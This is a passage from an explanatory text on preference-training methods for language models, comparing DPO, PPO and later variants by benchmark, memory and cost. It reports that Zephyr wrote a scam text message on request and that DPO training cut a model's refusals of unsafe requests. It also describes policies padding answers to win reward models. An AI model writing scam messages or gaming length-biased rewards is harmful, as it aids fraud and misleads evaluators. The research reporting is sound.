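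The judge is a more serious problem. GPT-4 graded both benchmarks and had also chosen the answers that Zephyr learned from. Tunstall and colleagues acknowledge that GPT-4 gives higher scores to models trained on its own output and to long answers that may be wrong. Part of Zephyr's lead over Llama 2-Chat could therefore come from a closer match to GPT-4's preferences.

Zephyr was also trained only for helpfulness. When asked to write a scam text message, it wrote one and added a note that the message was for educational purposes.

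### What the ablations separate

The team trained Mistral 7B in several ways to find out which steps mattered.

| Training | MT-Bench | AlpacaEval wins |
|---|---|---|
| DPO only, one pass | 4.76 | 30.8% |
| SFT on UltraChat | 6.64 | 85.7% |
| SFT on UltraChat, then SFT on UltraFeedback's best answers | 6.19 | 78.5% |
| SFT on UltraChat, then one pass of DPO | 7.00 | 86.1% |
| Final model, with three passes of DPO | 7.34 | 90.6% |

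Without SFT, the model had not learned the format of a conversation. In one example it answered a riddle correctly, then kept printing the markers that separate the speakers' turns. DPO compares answers that a chat model might give, but a base model rarely produces such answers.

The third and fourth rows are the most informative, because both runs used UltraFeedback. Imitating the best answers made the model worse, while learning from comparisons of better and worse answers improved its MT-Bench score. InstructGPT's experiments did not show whether more example answers could have replaced preference training. Here they could not, although the "best" of four answers was sometimes still poor, and SFT used a much higher learning rate.

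One pass of DPO raised the AlpacaEval score by only 0.4 points, well within the margin of error of about 1.2. Further passes clearly improved the model's benchmark scores, even though it could already order almost all its training pairs correctly after the first pass, which is normally a sign of overfitting. However, when SFT had run for more than one pass, longer DPO training made the model worse.

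### Memory for 7 billion parameters

DPO trains one model and keeps one frozen copy for reference. By the 16-byte rule, this comes to half of what PPO needs.

| Method | Models in training | Frozen models | Total before activations |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 1 × 112 GB | None | 112 GB |
| DPO, reference probabilities computed beforehand | 1 × 112 GB | None | 112 GB |
| DPO | 1 × 112 GB | 1 × 14 GB | 126 GB |
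| PPO | 2 × 112 GB | 2 × 14 GB | 252 GB |

The reference model never changes and the answers are fixed, so the log-probabilities it assigns to them are the same in every pass. A team can compute them once, save them and unload the reference model. For Zephyr's 64,000 pairs, that means saving 128,000 numbers, or about half a megabyte.

Lambert says this cuts peak memory by 50%. For full fine-tuning, the rule gives only 11%, since the frozen copy takes 14 GB of the 126. His figure is more accurate when training the model takes less memory. With the 19 GB LoRA set-up from Hydra-RLHF, removing a separate 14 GB copy would save 42%, although switching off the adapter achieves the same saving.

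Activations take additional memory. Each pair contains two answers, so DPO needs about twice the activation memory of SFT for the same number of prompts, unless the team uses smaller batches. The 126 GB comes to about 8 GB on each of Zephyr's 16 GPUs. The model would have fitted on a single eight-GPU server, and the additional GPUs mainly saved time.

DPO still needs a model that has been through SFT, and pairs of answers in which people or a stronger model have marked the better one. Zephyr's training was cheap because Cui and colleagues had already paid for GPT-4's judgements and published them. The answers judged came from 17 other models, so none were Zephyr's own. Later recipes often add answers from the model being trained, to correct the mistakes it makes.

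### The price of AI feedback

Three sources compare the price of AI and human labels. The estimate in *RLAIF vs. RLHF* (2023) leaves out the cost of training annotators and setting up AI labelling. *HRLAIF* gives prices for ranking nine answers to one prompt, with GPT-3.5 as the judge. Lambert gives rough prices for 2026.

| Source | Unit | AI | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, 2023 | One comparison | $0.06 | $0.67 |
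| *HRLAIF*, 2024 | Nine answers to one prompt | ¥0.32 ($0.04) | About ¥150 ($21) |
| Lambert, 2026 | One preference | Under $0.01 | $1 to over $10 |

The price advantage of AI labels over human labels grew from about 11 times in 2023 to at least 100 times in 2026, because models became cheaper while human labor did not. At the estimated $4 to $7 that Meta paid per comparison, 64,000 human labels would cost $256,000 to $448,000. The same number of AI labels would cost less than $640 at 2026 prices, so even a small team can afford new labels every time its model changes.

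Human and synthetic preference labels differ in their errors as well as their price. Lambert describes synthetic preferences as "low-noise and high-bias". A majority vote removes much of the random error in human labels. A model judge is more consistent, but it repeats the same mistakes across the whole dataset, so buying more labels from it doesn't remove them.

Researchers have found that model judges can favour an answer because of its position in the prompt, its length or its style, and that GPT-4 tends to prefer text that resembles its own. The wording of the instructions also matters. When Rafailov and colleagues asked GPT-4 only which summary was better, it picked DPO's over PPO's 47% of the time. When they also asked for conciseness, the figure rose to 54%, closer to the 58% from human judges. With the simpler question, GPT-4 preferred longer and more repetitive summaries than people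 did.

Judges are also less reliable when an answer is hard to check. In *HRLAIF*, GPT-3.5 labelled problem-solving prompts much less accurately than open questions. Having it work through multiple-choice and mathematics problems in several steps raised overall accuracy by 9.75% and the price per prompt only from ¥0.32 to ¥0.35.

Terms of service can rule out a judge. OpenAI and Anthropic restrict the use of their models' output to build competing models, and preference labels are output. A company that plans to sell its model can avoid the problem by using an open-weight judge whose licence allows this use. The SmolLM3 and Olmo 3 teams did without a judge. They took the chosen answers from a large open model and the rejected ones from a very small model of the same family, assuming that the large model's answer would usually be better.

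### When the chosen answer becomes less likely

The DPO loss depends only on the difference between the two log-ratios. In the worked example, log-ratios of +2 and −3 gave a loss of 0.474. Log-ratios of −2 and −7 give the same loss, even though the chosen answer is then about 14% as likely as under the reference model.

This happens often. *On the Sparsity of Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) records the average log-probabilities while GPT-2 Medium trained on 100 of Anthropic's pairs.

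| Passes over the data | Chosen answers | Rejected answers | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −247.2 | −258.9 | 11.7 |
| 100 | −280.5 | −334.5 | 54.0 |
| 1,000 | −308.3 | −436.9 | 128.6 |

Chosen answers also become less likely in ordinary training runs, which are far shorter than 1,000 passes. *DPO-Shift* (2025) found the same drop on held-out test data. In *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (2026), Pipano, Sabach and colleagues tracked individual answers while training the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 on Reddit summaries. Of the chosen answers that lost probability in the first pass, 99.63% kept losing it in each of the next three.

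Their model also got worse with more training. GPT-4 preferred its summaries to those of the starting model 51.8% of the time after one pass, 45.0% after two and 34.7% after four. A modified loss that strengthens the penalty as an answer loses probability kept the figure near 51%. Zephyr improved over three passes, but the two runs used different models and data, and Zephyr's β was ten times as high. A higher β holds a policy closer to its reference.

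Pipano and colleagues also offer an explanation. The KL penalty in the original objective covers every possible answer, but they prove that a penalty covering only the answers in the dataset leads to the same DPO loss. The loss therefore doesn't force the policy to stay close to the reference model on answers outside the dataset. If one of those answers has a reward at least as high as both answers in a pair, the best policy under the narrower penalty cuts the probability of each answer in the pair to at most 37% of its original value.

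The lost probability has to go to other answers, and the effect on users depends on which ones. Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) call this likelihood displacement in *Unintentional Unalignment*. It is harmless if the probability moves to a paraphrase of the chosen answer, but the probability can also move to an answer with the opposite meaning. The researchers trained the small model OLMo-1B on single prompts to prefer "No" to "Never". On average, the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to as low as 0.01, and versions of "Yes" were among the words that gained the most probability.

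A language model represents each word as a list of numbers, and a DPO update moves the model along the difference between the lists for the chosen and rejected words. "No" and "Never" share most of their meaning, so subtracting one from the other removes the negation. The remainder can point towards an unrelated word or even "Yes".

For longer answers, Razin and colleagues derived a score that predicts which pairs cause the trouble:

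score = h⁺ · h⁻ − ‖h⁺‖²

Here h⁺ and h⁻ are the sums of the model's internal vectors over the tokens of the chosen and rejected answers. The score is high when the model represents the two answers similarly. The researchers trained models on groups of 512 UltraFeedback pairs, sorted by score. Chosen answers lost more probability in groups with higher scores and gained probability in the lowest-scoring group. The number of characters that differed between the two answers was not a useful predictor.

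The most worrying result came when the researchers used DPO to train Llama-3-8B-Instruct solely to refuse unsafe requests, using pairs of its own answers. Its refusal rate on those requests fell from 74.4% to 33.4%. In more than 70% of the pairs, both answers were refusals, so DPO lowered the probability of one refusal to favour another, and probability moved to answers that complied. Training on only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-adjusted scores raised the refusal rate instead.

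Another remedy is to add the SFT loss on the chosen answer to the DPO loss, which pushes that answer's probability back up. In *The Alignment Tax Is Graded* (2026), a loss of this kind largely suppressed the decline, though the study had no run without the SFT term for comparison. Razin and colleagues found that adding the SFT term stopped the fall in refusals but helped less than filtering the data.

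For ordinary chat training, displacement may often be harmless, since DPO has improved many models in spite of it. The risk is greater for tasks with few correct answers, because probability that leaves a correct answer is likely to end up on a wrong one. *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) cites four studies in which DPO tended to weaken mathematics and reasoning. Teams can detect displacement by tracking the log-probability of the chosen answers, which every DPO run already computes. A team that tracks only the loss or the margin will miss it, because both improve while the chosen answers become less likely.

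## Tülu 2.5: PPO and DPO compared on the same data

DPO needs half of PPO's memory and generates no answers during training. Zephyr's scores could not show whether DPO produces worse models, because Zephyr and the PPO model it was compared with had different base models. In *Unpacking DPO and PPO*, Ivison, Wang and colleagues (2024) ran both methods on the same model and data. The team, from the non-profit Allen Institute for AI and the University of Washington, released the resulting models as Tülu 2.5.

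Most runs started from Tülu 2 13B, a 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 model that had already been through SFT. The team changed the preference data, the algorithm, the reward model and the training prompts in turn, and tested each resulting model on 11 benchmarks in six groups: factual knowledge, reasoning, coding, truthfulness, safety and instruction following. The overall score is the average of the six group scores, and the SFT model scored 56.8.

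### The choice of data

For the data comparison, the team used DPO on 14 public datasets. The table shows six of them.

| Preference data | Source of the preferences | Pairs | Overall score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena 2024 | Volunteers | 34,269 | 51.5 |
| SHP-2 | Votes on web posts | 500,000 | 56.9 |
| HelpSteer | People | 9,270 | 58.0 |
| Anthropic | People | 158,530 | 58.1 |
| Nectar | Language models | 180,099 | 59.2 |
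| UltraFeedback | GPT-4 | 60,908 | 61.0 |

The best and worst datasets scored 9.5 points apart, and size explains little of the difference. HelpSteer matched Anthropic's data with about a seventeenth as many pairs. Chatbot Arena's low score comes mainly from safety, which fell from 91.8 to 58.1, apparently because its volunteers often preferred the more toxic answer.

In HelpSteer and UltraFeedback, labellers rate several qualities separately, and the team averaged these ratings to choose the better answer. Using UltraFeedback's single overall rating instead lowered the score from 61.0 to 60.3. The strength of the models that wrote the answers mattered less. Training on subsets of 10,000 pairs from strong, middling and weak models gave scores of 57.3, 58.1 and 57.5. No dataset changed the factual knowledge score by more than a point.

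### The choice of algorithm

Ivison and colleagues then ran PPO on five of the datasets, cutting the larger ones to 60,908 pairs. They trained the reward model and the DPO model on the same pairs, and used the prompts from those pairs for PPO.

| Preference data | DPO | PPO | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| StackExchange | 56.7 | 57.3 | +0.6 |
| Chatbot Arena 2023 | 54.7 | 55.9 | +1.2 |
| Anthropic | 57.8 | 57.9 | +0.1 |
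| Nectar | 58.4 | 58.7 | +0.3 |
| UltraFeedback | 61.0 | 62.2 | +1.2 |

PPO beat DPO on all five datasets, by a statistically significant average of 0.7 points. It scored 2.9 points higher in coding, 2.3 in safety and 1.3 in reasoning, but 2.5 points lower in truthfulness. Only the coding gain appeared on every dataset. The safety gain came entirely from Chatbot Arena, where PPO lowered safety scores less than DPO did, and most of the reasoning gain came from Nectar. PPO models were also far more likely to write out their working on mathematics problems, which may explain part of their advantage there.

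### Reward models and prompts

A better reward model should help PPO, so the team tried a larger one (70 billion parameters) and a broader training set of about 260,000 pairs. They first tested each reward model on its own by using it to pick the best of 16 answers from the SFT model.

| Reward model | Training pairs | Gain from picking the best of 16 | GSM8K after PPO | Overall score after PPO |
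|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13 billion | UltraFeedback | +5.8 | 53.0% | 62.2 |
| 13 billion | Broad mix | +7.3 | 51.0% | 61.6 |
| 70 billion | UltraFeedback | +10.3 | 58.0% | 62.8 |
| 70 billion | Broad mix | +9.5 | 51.5% | 61.8 |

The larger reward model nearly doubled the gain from picking the best of 16 answers but raised the overall score after PPO by only 0.6 points. Most of that increase came from GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Training the 13-billion-parameter reward model on broader data made it better at judging answers, but the policy trained with it was slightly worse. A team that chooses its reward model by such tests alone could therefore pay for a better reward model without getting a better policy.

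The team also varied the unlabelled prompts used in PPO. With prompts from GSM8K's training set and a 70-billion-parameter reward model, accuracy on the GSM8K test set rose from 46% after SFT to 62% after PPO. Shifting the general prompt mix towards mathematics and code did not help, and the best overall score fell from 62.8 to 62.4.

The ranking held on a newer base model, the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3. DPO scored 64.1, PPO with a reward model of the same size scored 64.9, and PPO with the 70-billion-parameter reward model scored 65.8.

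### What the extra points cost in time

PPO on UltraFeedback took three days on a size-256 cluster of Google's TPUv3 processors, after about 10 hours spent training the reward model. DPO took 9 hours. Including the reward model, PPO took about nine times as long as DPO, and used up to 18 times the processor-hours if DPO ran on the team's smaller, size-128 cluster.

Generation took up more than 95% of PPO's training time. When Ivison and colleagues generated 512 answers at a time instead of 64, training time fell from 60 hours to 12, but the score fell from 61.7 to 61.1, almost the same as DPO's 61.0. The 64-answer set-up had scored 62.2 in the main comparison, so differences of half a point may be partly chance. Modern inference engines would make generation faster, so the ratio of nine probably overstates the gap between PPO and DPO for a team starting now.

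### A loss with more than one solution

Xu, Fu and colleagues argue in *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?* (ICML 2024) that DPO has a deeper problem. They prove that every policy PPO can reach under ideal conditions also minimises the DPO loss, but the DPO loss has other solutions that PPO would never produce.

Their example has three possible answers and one preference pair, in which A beats B. Nobody has compared C with anything.

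| Probability of each answer | A (chosen) | B (rejected) | C (not in the data) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| One policy that minimises the DPO loss | 0.1 | 0 | 0.9 |
| PPO's solution | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Since the reference model gives A and B equal probability, the DPO loss reduces to log(1 + (b/a)^β), where a and b are the policy's probabilities for A and B. This loss is at its minimum whenever b is zero and a is positive, regardless of how much probability the policy gives C. PPO avoids C because its KL penalty applies to everything the policy generates, and the penalty is infinite for an answer the reference model would never give.

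The same problem arises in a real language model, which gives every answer some probability. With β at 0.1, a policy with 0.9 on A and 0.009 on B has a loss of 0.489. So does a policy with 0.1 on A and 0.001 on B, which answers with C about 90% of the time. The loss doesn't favour either policy, so DPO could end up at either. In Razin and colleagues' refusal experiment, the same thing happened in a full-sized model, where probability moved from refusals to unsafe answers.

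### Dialogue and code

Xu and colleagues compared PPO and DPO on dialogue with 7-billion-parameter Llama models and on programming with Code Llama. On Anthropic's preference data, GPT-4 rated PPO's answer better in 42% of comparisons and DPO's in 30%, with the rest tied.

On SafeRLHF, a second dialogue dataset, DPO's results depended heavily on its starting point. DPO gave safe answers only 55.4% of the time when trained from a general SFT model. Extra SFT on the dataset's safe answers raised this to 71.8%, and removing pairs in which both answers were safe or both unsafe raised it to 95.8%. PPO reached 99.5% without either step, and its answers were more helpful.

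The widest gaps between PPO and DPO were in code, where a program counts as correct if it passes the test cases. The table gives results for the 34-billion-parameter Code Llama. On APPS, the model gets five attempts at each problem. On CodeContests, it writes 1,000 programs per problem, and the team submits up to ten that pass the public tests. Iterative DPO repeats DPO on newly generated answers.

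| Test | SFT | DPO | Iterative DPO | PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| APPS, introductory | 38.6% | – | 34.2% | 44.4% |
| APPS, competition | 3.9% | – | 3.7% | 9.1% |
| CodeContests | 15.2% | 0.0% | 3.2% | 22.4% |

DPO's score of zero needs some caution because the run had collapsed. The SFT model solved 15% of the problems, but after DPO it wrote meaningless fragments. The preference pairs also came from programs supplied with the dataset rather than from the model's own output. PPO did not always improve on SFT either. With the 7-billion-parameter Code Llama, PPO solved 29.4% of the introductory problems, compared with 30.0% for SFT.

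PPO needed careful settings to win. A basic version with a batch of 64 answers cut the 34-billion-parameter model's introductory score from 38.6% to 18.0%. Three changes, added one after another, turned the loss into a gain:

- Advantage normalisation rescales the advantages in each batch to a common average and spread. It brought the score back to 38.1%.
- A larger batch raised it to 42.3%. In their conference slides, Xu and colleagues recommend at least 512 answers.
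- A moving reference model, whose weights slowly follow the policy's, raised it to 44.4%. A fixed one can hold the policy too close to the SFT model on hard tasks.

On Anthropic's dialogue data, the same three changes raised the reward score only slightly, from 0.706 to 0.718, so a team that tunes PPO on chat could easily miss settings that determine whether PPO works on code.

### Fresh answers or a different loss

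PPO's lead could come from its loss or from training on newly generated answers. In *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms*, Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024) separated the two by keeping the loss the same. They used IPO, a close relative of DPO, on four preference datasets. As in Gao and colleagues' experiments, a large "gold" model replaced human judges.

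The offline version trained directly on the gold model's labels. The online version used those labels to train a smaller preference model, which then judged new answers from the policy. Online training gave better answers at the same KL divergence from the SFT model, and its best results were higher on all four datasets.

The team then saved every pair from an online run and trained a new model on them. Training on the pairs in their original order reproduces the online run exactly. Training on them in random order removed most of the advantage on three of the four datasets, though a little shuffling did no harm. The pairs seem to help most while the model is still writing answers like them. For the moon prompt, an early pair might compare an encyclopaedic answer with a simple one, and a late pair might compare two simple answers. A model that sees the late pair first is unlikely to write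 either answer at that stage, so the comparison doesn't correct anything it currently does.

Tang and colleagues generated pairs with the finished online policy, which was much better than the SFT model, but training offline on those pairs produced a model only slightly better than SFT. Pairs close to what the starting model would write worked better, so a team that can generate answers only once is better off generating them with its own SFT model.

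They also found that offline policies ranked 60–70% of the preference pairs correctly, while online policies ranked fewer than half correctly but wrote better answers. Accuracy on the training pairs, which many DPO programs display, is therefore a poor guide to the finished model's quality.

In these experiments, the preference model used for online training learns from the same labels as offline training, so fresh answers add no new information about what people want. Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025) prove in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* that, under idealised conditions, online and offline training should produce equally good policies. But when they trained Pythia models on Reddit summaries with the DPO loss and identical settings, changing only the pairs, online training produced better results. For the online version, they sampled 25 summaries per prompt and paired the best with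 the worst, according to a reward model trained on the original labels. A round of online training also improved a model that had already been through DPO.

Swamy and colleagues considered several explanations for the gap. One, from *The Importance of Online Data* (2024), is that DPO needs pairs that cover more of the possible answers to keep the policy near the reference model. This fits Xu and colleagues' example with answer C, but in earlier work, adding to DPO a KL penalty on fresh answers closed only part of the gap. Swamy and colleagues favour the explanation that judging a summary is simpler than writing one. The reward model can therefore learn to judge from limited data, and online training then searches only among policies that satisfy the reward model. In support, they found that a reward model much smaller than the policy picked the best summary about as well as one the same size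 as the policy.

In *Towards Bridging the Gap Between Offline and Iterative Alignment via Preference Distillation*, Zhang (2026) also found in controlled experiments that a separate, explicit preference model was a key reason for iterative DPO's lead. Zhang's offline method, which first trains such a model and then transfers its preferences to the policy, performed about as well as iterative DPO with about 42% less training time. The preference model can't be the whole explanation, though, because Tang and colleagues' shuffled pairs were also labelled by a preference model and still gave poor results.

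### Online and iterative DPO

If fresh answers matter most, a team can add them to DPO without returning to PPO. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes this online version of DPO. At every step, the current policy generates several answers to each prompt and a reward model scores them. The highest- and lowest-scoring answers become the chosen and rejected pair for an ordinary DPO update.

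Iterative DPO does the same in large rounds. The model answers the whole set of prompts, a judge labels pairs of answers, the model trains on them, and the new version writes the answers for the next round.

Online DPO and iterative DPO both avoid PPO's critic. For a model with 7 billion parameters, adding the reward model brings online DPO's memory use to 140 GB before activations, compared with 252 GB for PPO. Iterative DPO can generate, judge and train one after another, so its peak memory need not exceed ordinary DPO's 126 GB.

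Generating new answers makes training slower again. At the generation speed measured for OpenRLHF, producing two for each of UltraFeedback's 64,000 prompts would take roughly 150 GPU-hours, or $600 at $4 per GPU-hour, whereas a whole Zephyr experiment took 32 to 64 GPU-hours. Each further round would cost the same again, plus the cost of new labels, which most teams can afford only if a model produces them. A reward model used for labelling can also become unreliable as the policy changes, as Meta's team warned about Llama 2-Chat.

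### How often the answers need refreshing

In *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025), mostly at Meta, tested how up to date the model that writes the training answers must be. They trained the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 Instruct with DPO and varied how many updates they made before bringing the answer-writing model up to date. In the offline version, that model never changed. They also ran GRPO, which compares several answers to the same prompt instead of using PPO's critic.

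A program checked the final answers to mathematics problems. For general requests, an open reward model scored the responses, and GPT-4 models judged the trained policies on AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard.

| Training | Updates between refreshes | Math500 | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | – | 47.4% | 27.3% | 27.8 |
| Offline DPO | Never refreshed | 53.7% | 53.2% | 38.2 |
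| Semi-online DPO | 100 | 58.9% | – | – |
| Semi-online DPO | 10 | 57.2% | 81.6% | 43.0 |
| Semi-online DPO | 5 | – | 78.7% | 49.8 |
| Online DPO | 1 | 58.7% | 83.1% | 50.4 |
| GRPO | 1 | 58.1% | 75.2% | 54.3 |

Offline DPO did worse on every test, even though its pairs came from the starting model itself. On mathematics, refreshing every 100 updates worked as well as refreshing after every one. This saves time because separate processors can generate the answers for the next 100 updates in parallel. On general requests, an interval of 100 made training unstable, and the best interval depended on the benchmark.

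These results revise the conclusion of 2024. Xu and colleagues' iterative DPO had failed on code, where correctness can also be checked, but Lanchantin and colleagues found that online DPO performed about as well as reinforcement learning on mathematics. At least for this model, the choice of loss matters less than how recently the answers were generated. They also saw no substantial drop in the probability of chosen answers, and adding the SFT loss did not help.

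The study covers only one starting model, and on general requests the policies learned to write longer answers because the reward model scored them higher. Online DPO also had instabilities, for example on mathematics, where answers could suddenly shrink to almost nothing if the reference model stayed fixed. The experiments used at least 40 H200 GPUs, so they are better evidence that the method works than that a small team can run it.

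### Why many teams still chose DPO

Defenders of DPO can cite Ivison and colleagues' finding that moving from Anthropic's pairs to UltraFeedback raised DPO's score by 2.9 points, four times the average gain from switching from DPO to PPO. A team could complete about nine DPO runs with different data in the time one PPO run takes. Ivison and colleagues took a similar approach, using DPO to screen 14 datasets and PPO on only five. *Explicit Preference Optimization* (2025) accepts that online training may often give better results but still defends work on offline methods.

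The argument is weaker once a team has found its data, because PPO still added 1.2 points over DPO on UltraFeedback, and more DPO runs on the same pairs might not match that gain. It is also weaker for code and mathematics, where the gaps between PPO and DPO were largest and a program can check new answers at almost no cost.

Large developers also used DPO. Ivison and colleagues list Tülu 2 and Mistral's Mixtral-Instruct among the strong models trained with it. Meta used PPO for Llama 2-Chat but switched to DPO for Llama 3, whose largest version has 405 billion parameters. Meta reported that DPO needed less compute than PPO at that scale and did better on instruction-following tests. But it ran DPO in several rounds with new comparisons rather than on a fixed dataset.

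## Twenty variants of DPO tested under one protocol

DPO's loss takes only a few lines of code, so it is easy to modify, and researchers have published more than 20 variants. Most papers reported gains over the original, but each used its own models, data and tests. *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?* (Li, 2026) trained DPO and 19 variants under the same conditions and found no variant reliably better than the original.

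Four of the variants show what researchers were trying to improve. The table gives their requirements for a 7-billion-parameter model, with memory before activations.

| Method | Problem it addresses | Training data | Stages | Memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | – | Pairs | SFT, then DPO | 126 GB |
| IPO | Overfitting to near-certain preferences | Pairs | SFT, then IPO | 126 GB |
| KTO | The need for pairs | Single answers marked good or bad | SFT, then KTO | 126 GB |
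| ORPO | The separate SFT stage and the reference model | Pairs | One | 112 GB |
| SimPO | The reference model and length bias | Pairs | SFT, then SimPO | 112 GB |

ORPO and SimPO save 14 GB of memory because they don't use a reference model. DPO can save the same amount if the reference probabilities are computed before training.

### IPO: a limit on the gap

Most preference datasets have one label per pair, so every preference looks certain, even where a second labeller would have disagreed. The DPO loss keeps falling as the gap between the two log-ratios grows, and it never reaches a minimum on such data. Identity preference optimisation (IPO) sets a target for the gap instead:

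IPO loss = ( log [π(y⁺|x) / π_ref(y⁺|x)] − log [π(y⁻|x) / π_ref(y⁻|x)] − 1/(2τ) )²

The constant τ has the same role as β in DPO. At τ = 0.1, the target gap is 5. The log-ratios in the earlier DPO example were +2 and −3, a gap of exactly 5, so IPO would leave that gap unchanged, while DPO would keep widening it. If the gap reached 30, IPO would shrink it back toward 5.

When labellers disagree, the gap at which each loss settles depends on how many of them prefer the chosen answer. The gaps below are for β and τ at 0.1.

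| Labellers who prefer the chosen answer | DPO's gap | IPO's gap |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 13.9 | 3.0 |
| 99% | 46.0 | 4.9 |
| 100% | No limit | 5.0 |

*From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (Raheja and Pochhi, 2026) describes IPO's target as a form of regularisation that DPO lacks. The original case for IPO was mainly theoretical, and early tests were disappointing. *SimPO* (Meng, Xia and Chen, 2024) compared IPO with DPO on four models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, two base and two instruction-tuned, and IPO scored lower on AlpacaEval 2 in all four cases.

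### KTO: single labels

A company that runs a chatbot may have many thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks but no pairs, because users usually see only one answer. Kahneman-Tversky optimisation (KTO) trains on those single labels. It first gives each answer a score:

s = β · ( log [π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)] − z )

The loss is λ₁ · [1 − sigmoid(s)] for a thumbs-up and λ₂ · [1 − sigmoid(−s)] for a thumbs-down, where s = β · (log-ratio − z). The baseline z is the average KL divergence between the policy and the reference model. With β at 0.1, z at 1 and both weights at 1, a thumbs-up answer with a log-ratio of +2 has a loss of 0.475, and a thumbs-down answer with a log-ratio of −3 has a loss of 0.401.

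The weights λ₁ and λ₂ let a team count one kind of label more heavily. The method is named after Kahneman and Tversky's prospect theory, in which people feel a loss more strongly than an equal gain.

KTO's gradient is largest when s is near zero and shrinks as s moves away from zero in either direction. Unlike DPO, KTO therefore learns little from answers whose labels strongly contradict the policy. This limits the damage from careless labelling mistakes, but it also means KTO can miss what difficult, correctly labelled examples would teach.

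KTO's developers reported in 2024 that it matched or beat training on pairs for models of 1 billion to 30 billion parameters. In Meng and colleagues' comparison, KTO scored below DPO on AlpacaEval 2 in all four cases. But they had pairs available, so their result is weak evidence of how KTO would perform for a team that has only clicks.

### ORPO: one stage

Odds ratio preference optimisation (ORPO) merges SFT with the preference stage. Hong, Lee and Thorne (2024), in *ORPO*, started from a weakness of SFT. When they trained a 350-million-parameter model only on the chosen answers in Anthropic's data, the rejected answers became more likely too. SFT had taught the model the general form of a dialogue, which good and bad answers share. ORPO adds a penalty for the rejected answer:

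ORPO loss = −log p(y⁺) − λ · log sigmoid( log [odds(y⁺) / odds(y⁻)] )

Here p(y) is the geometric mean of the answer's token probabilities, and odds(y) is p(y) / (1 − p(y)). If p is 0.5 for the chosen answer and 0.4 for the rejected one, the odds are 1 and 0.67. Their ratio is 1.5, and the penalty is −log 0.6 = 0.51. At λ = 0.1, the value used for Mistral 7B, this adds only 0.05 to an SFT loss of 0.69, so ORPO is mostly SFT with a small correction.

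Mistral 7B, trained with ORPO on UltraFeedback alone, scored 12.2% on AlpacaEval 2, a harder version of AlpacaEval that compares answers with GPT-4's. Zephyr, which had a separate SFT stage, scored 11.0%. The 1.2-point lead is small given that each score has a standard error of about one point. The 12.2% score also came from training on a cleaned version of the data, and the model trained on the original version scored 11.3%.

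### SimPO: no reference model

Simple preference optimisation (SimPO) keeps the SFT stage but drops the reference model. DPO rewards an answer for becoming more likely than it was under the reference model, but at the time of use a chatbot generates text from the policy alone. Meng and colleagues found that these two measures often disagree. In almost half of the training pairs that DPO's reward ranked correctly, the policy still gave the chosen answer a lower average log-probability than the rejected one. SimPO uses this average as the reward:

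SimPO loss = −log sigmoid( (β/|y⁺|) · log π(y⁺|x) − (β/|y⁻|) · log π(y⁻|x) − γ )

|y| is the number of tokens in an answer, and γ is a margin by which the chosen answer should win. Suppose the chosen answer has 50 tokens with an average log-probability of −1.0, and the rejected one has 20 tokens averaging −1.2. The totals are −50 and −24, so the chosen answer looks far worse simply because it is longer. By the averages, it leads by 0.2. With β = 2 and γ = 1, the loss is −log sigmoid(0.4 − 1) = 1.04, and the chosen answer meets the margin once its average lead reaches γ/β = 0.5.

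SimPO ran about 20% faster than a standard version of DPO and used about 10% less memory, close to the 11% expected from the 16-byte rule. Meng and colleagues reported that it beat DPO by up to 6.4 points on AlpacaEval 2 and 7.5 on Arena-Hard, a set of 500 difficult technical requests. Their best model, based on the 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2, ranked first among models under 10 billion parameters on Chatbot Arena in September 2024, although it also benefited from having its pairs labelled by a stronger reward model.

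### Length bias

People, reward models and model judges all tend to prefer longer answers. *From Approximation to Emergence* (Zhao, 2026) explains how this can start from a reasonable preference. Labellers may choose detailed answers because the short ones leave out important qualifications. A reward model trained on those choices learns that length predicts approval, and a policy trained against it then pads its answers.

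The same bias inflates benchmark scores when the judge is a language model. AlpacaEval 2 therefore reports both a raw win rate and a length-controlled one, which estimates the win rate for answers of equal length. The table shows Meng and colleagues' results for Mistral 7B Instruct. CPO (contrastive preference optimisation) resembles SimPO but uses total log-probabilities and adds an SFT term.

| Method | AlpacaEval 2, raw | AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled | Arena-Hard |
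|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 24.9% | 26.8% | 16.3% |
| CPO | 28.8% | 23.8% | 22.6% |
| SimPO | 34.8% | 32.1% | 21.0% |

CPO beats DPO by 3.9 points on the raw measure but loses by 3.0 once length is controlled. It also comes first on Arena-Hard, which applied no length penalty. CPO's answers were on average 50% longer than SimPO's, so its Arena-Hard lead may be due more to length than to quality.

SimPO's division by length was its most important feature. Without it, the Mistral base model wrote long, repetitive text, and its length-controlled score fell from 21.5% to 11.9%.

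### The March 2026 comparison

Li chose the mathematics test GSM8K, where a program checks only the final answer, so longer answers earn no extra credit. Li trained the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 Instruct with each of the 20 methods, using preference pairs built from the model's own answers to the 7,473 training problems. Li kept the learning rate, batch size and number of passes over the data the same for every method, and ran each method five times with different random seeds.

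The 100 runs took about 30 H100 GPU-hours, or $90 at Li's price of $3 per hour. The whole study, including roughly 240 runs and their evaluation, cost about $705.

The table shows nine of the 20 methods. Each p-value is the probability of observing at least as large a difference from DPO if the two methods were equally good.

| Method | Average accuracy | Standard deviation | Difference from DPO | p-value |
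|---|---|---|---|---|
| ORPO | 53.89% | 0.60 | +4.12 | 0.013 |
| DPOP | 53.62% | 1.80 | +3.85 | 0.019 |
| IPO | 52.36% | 0.75 | +2.59 | 0.061 |
| CPO | 51.43% | 1.57 | +1.67 | 0.219 |
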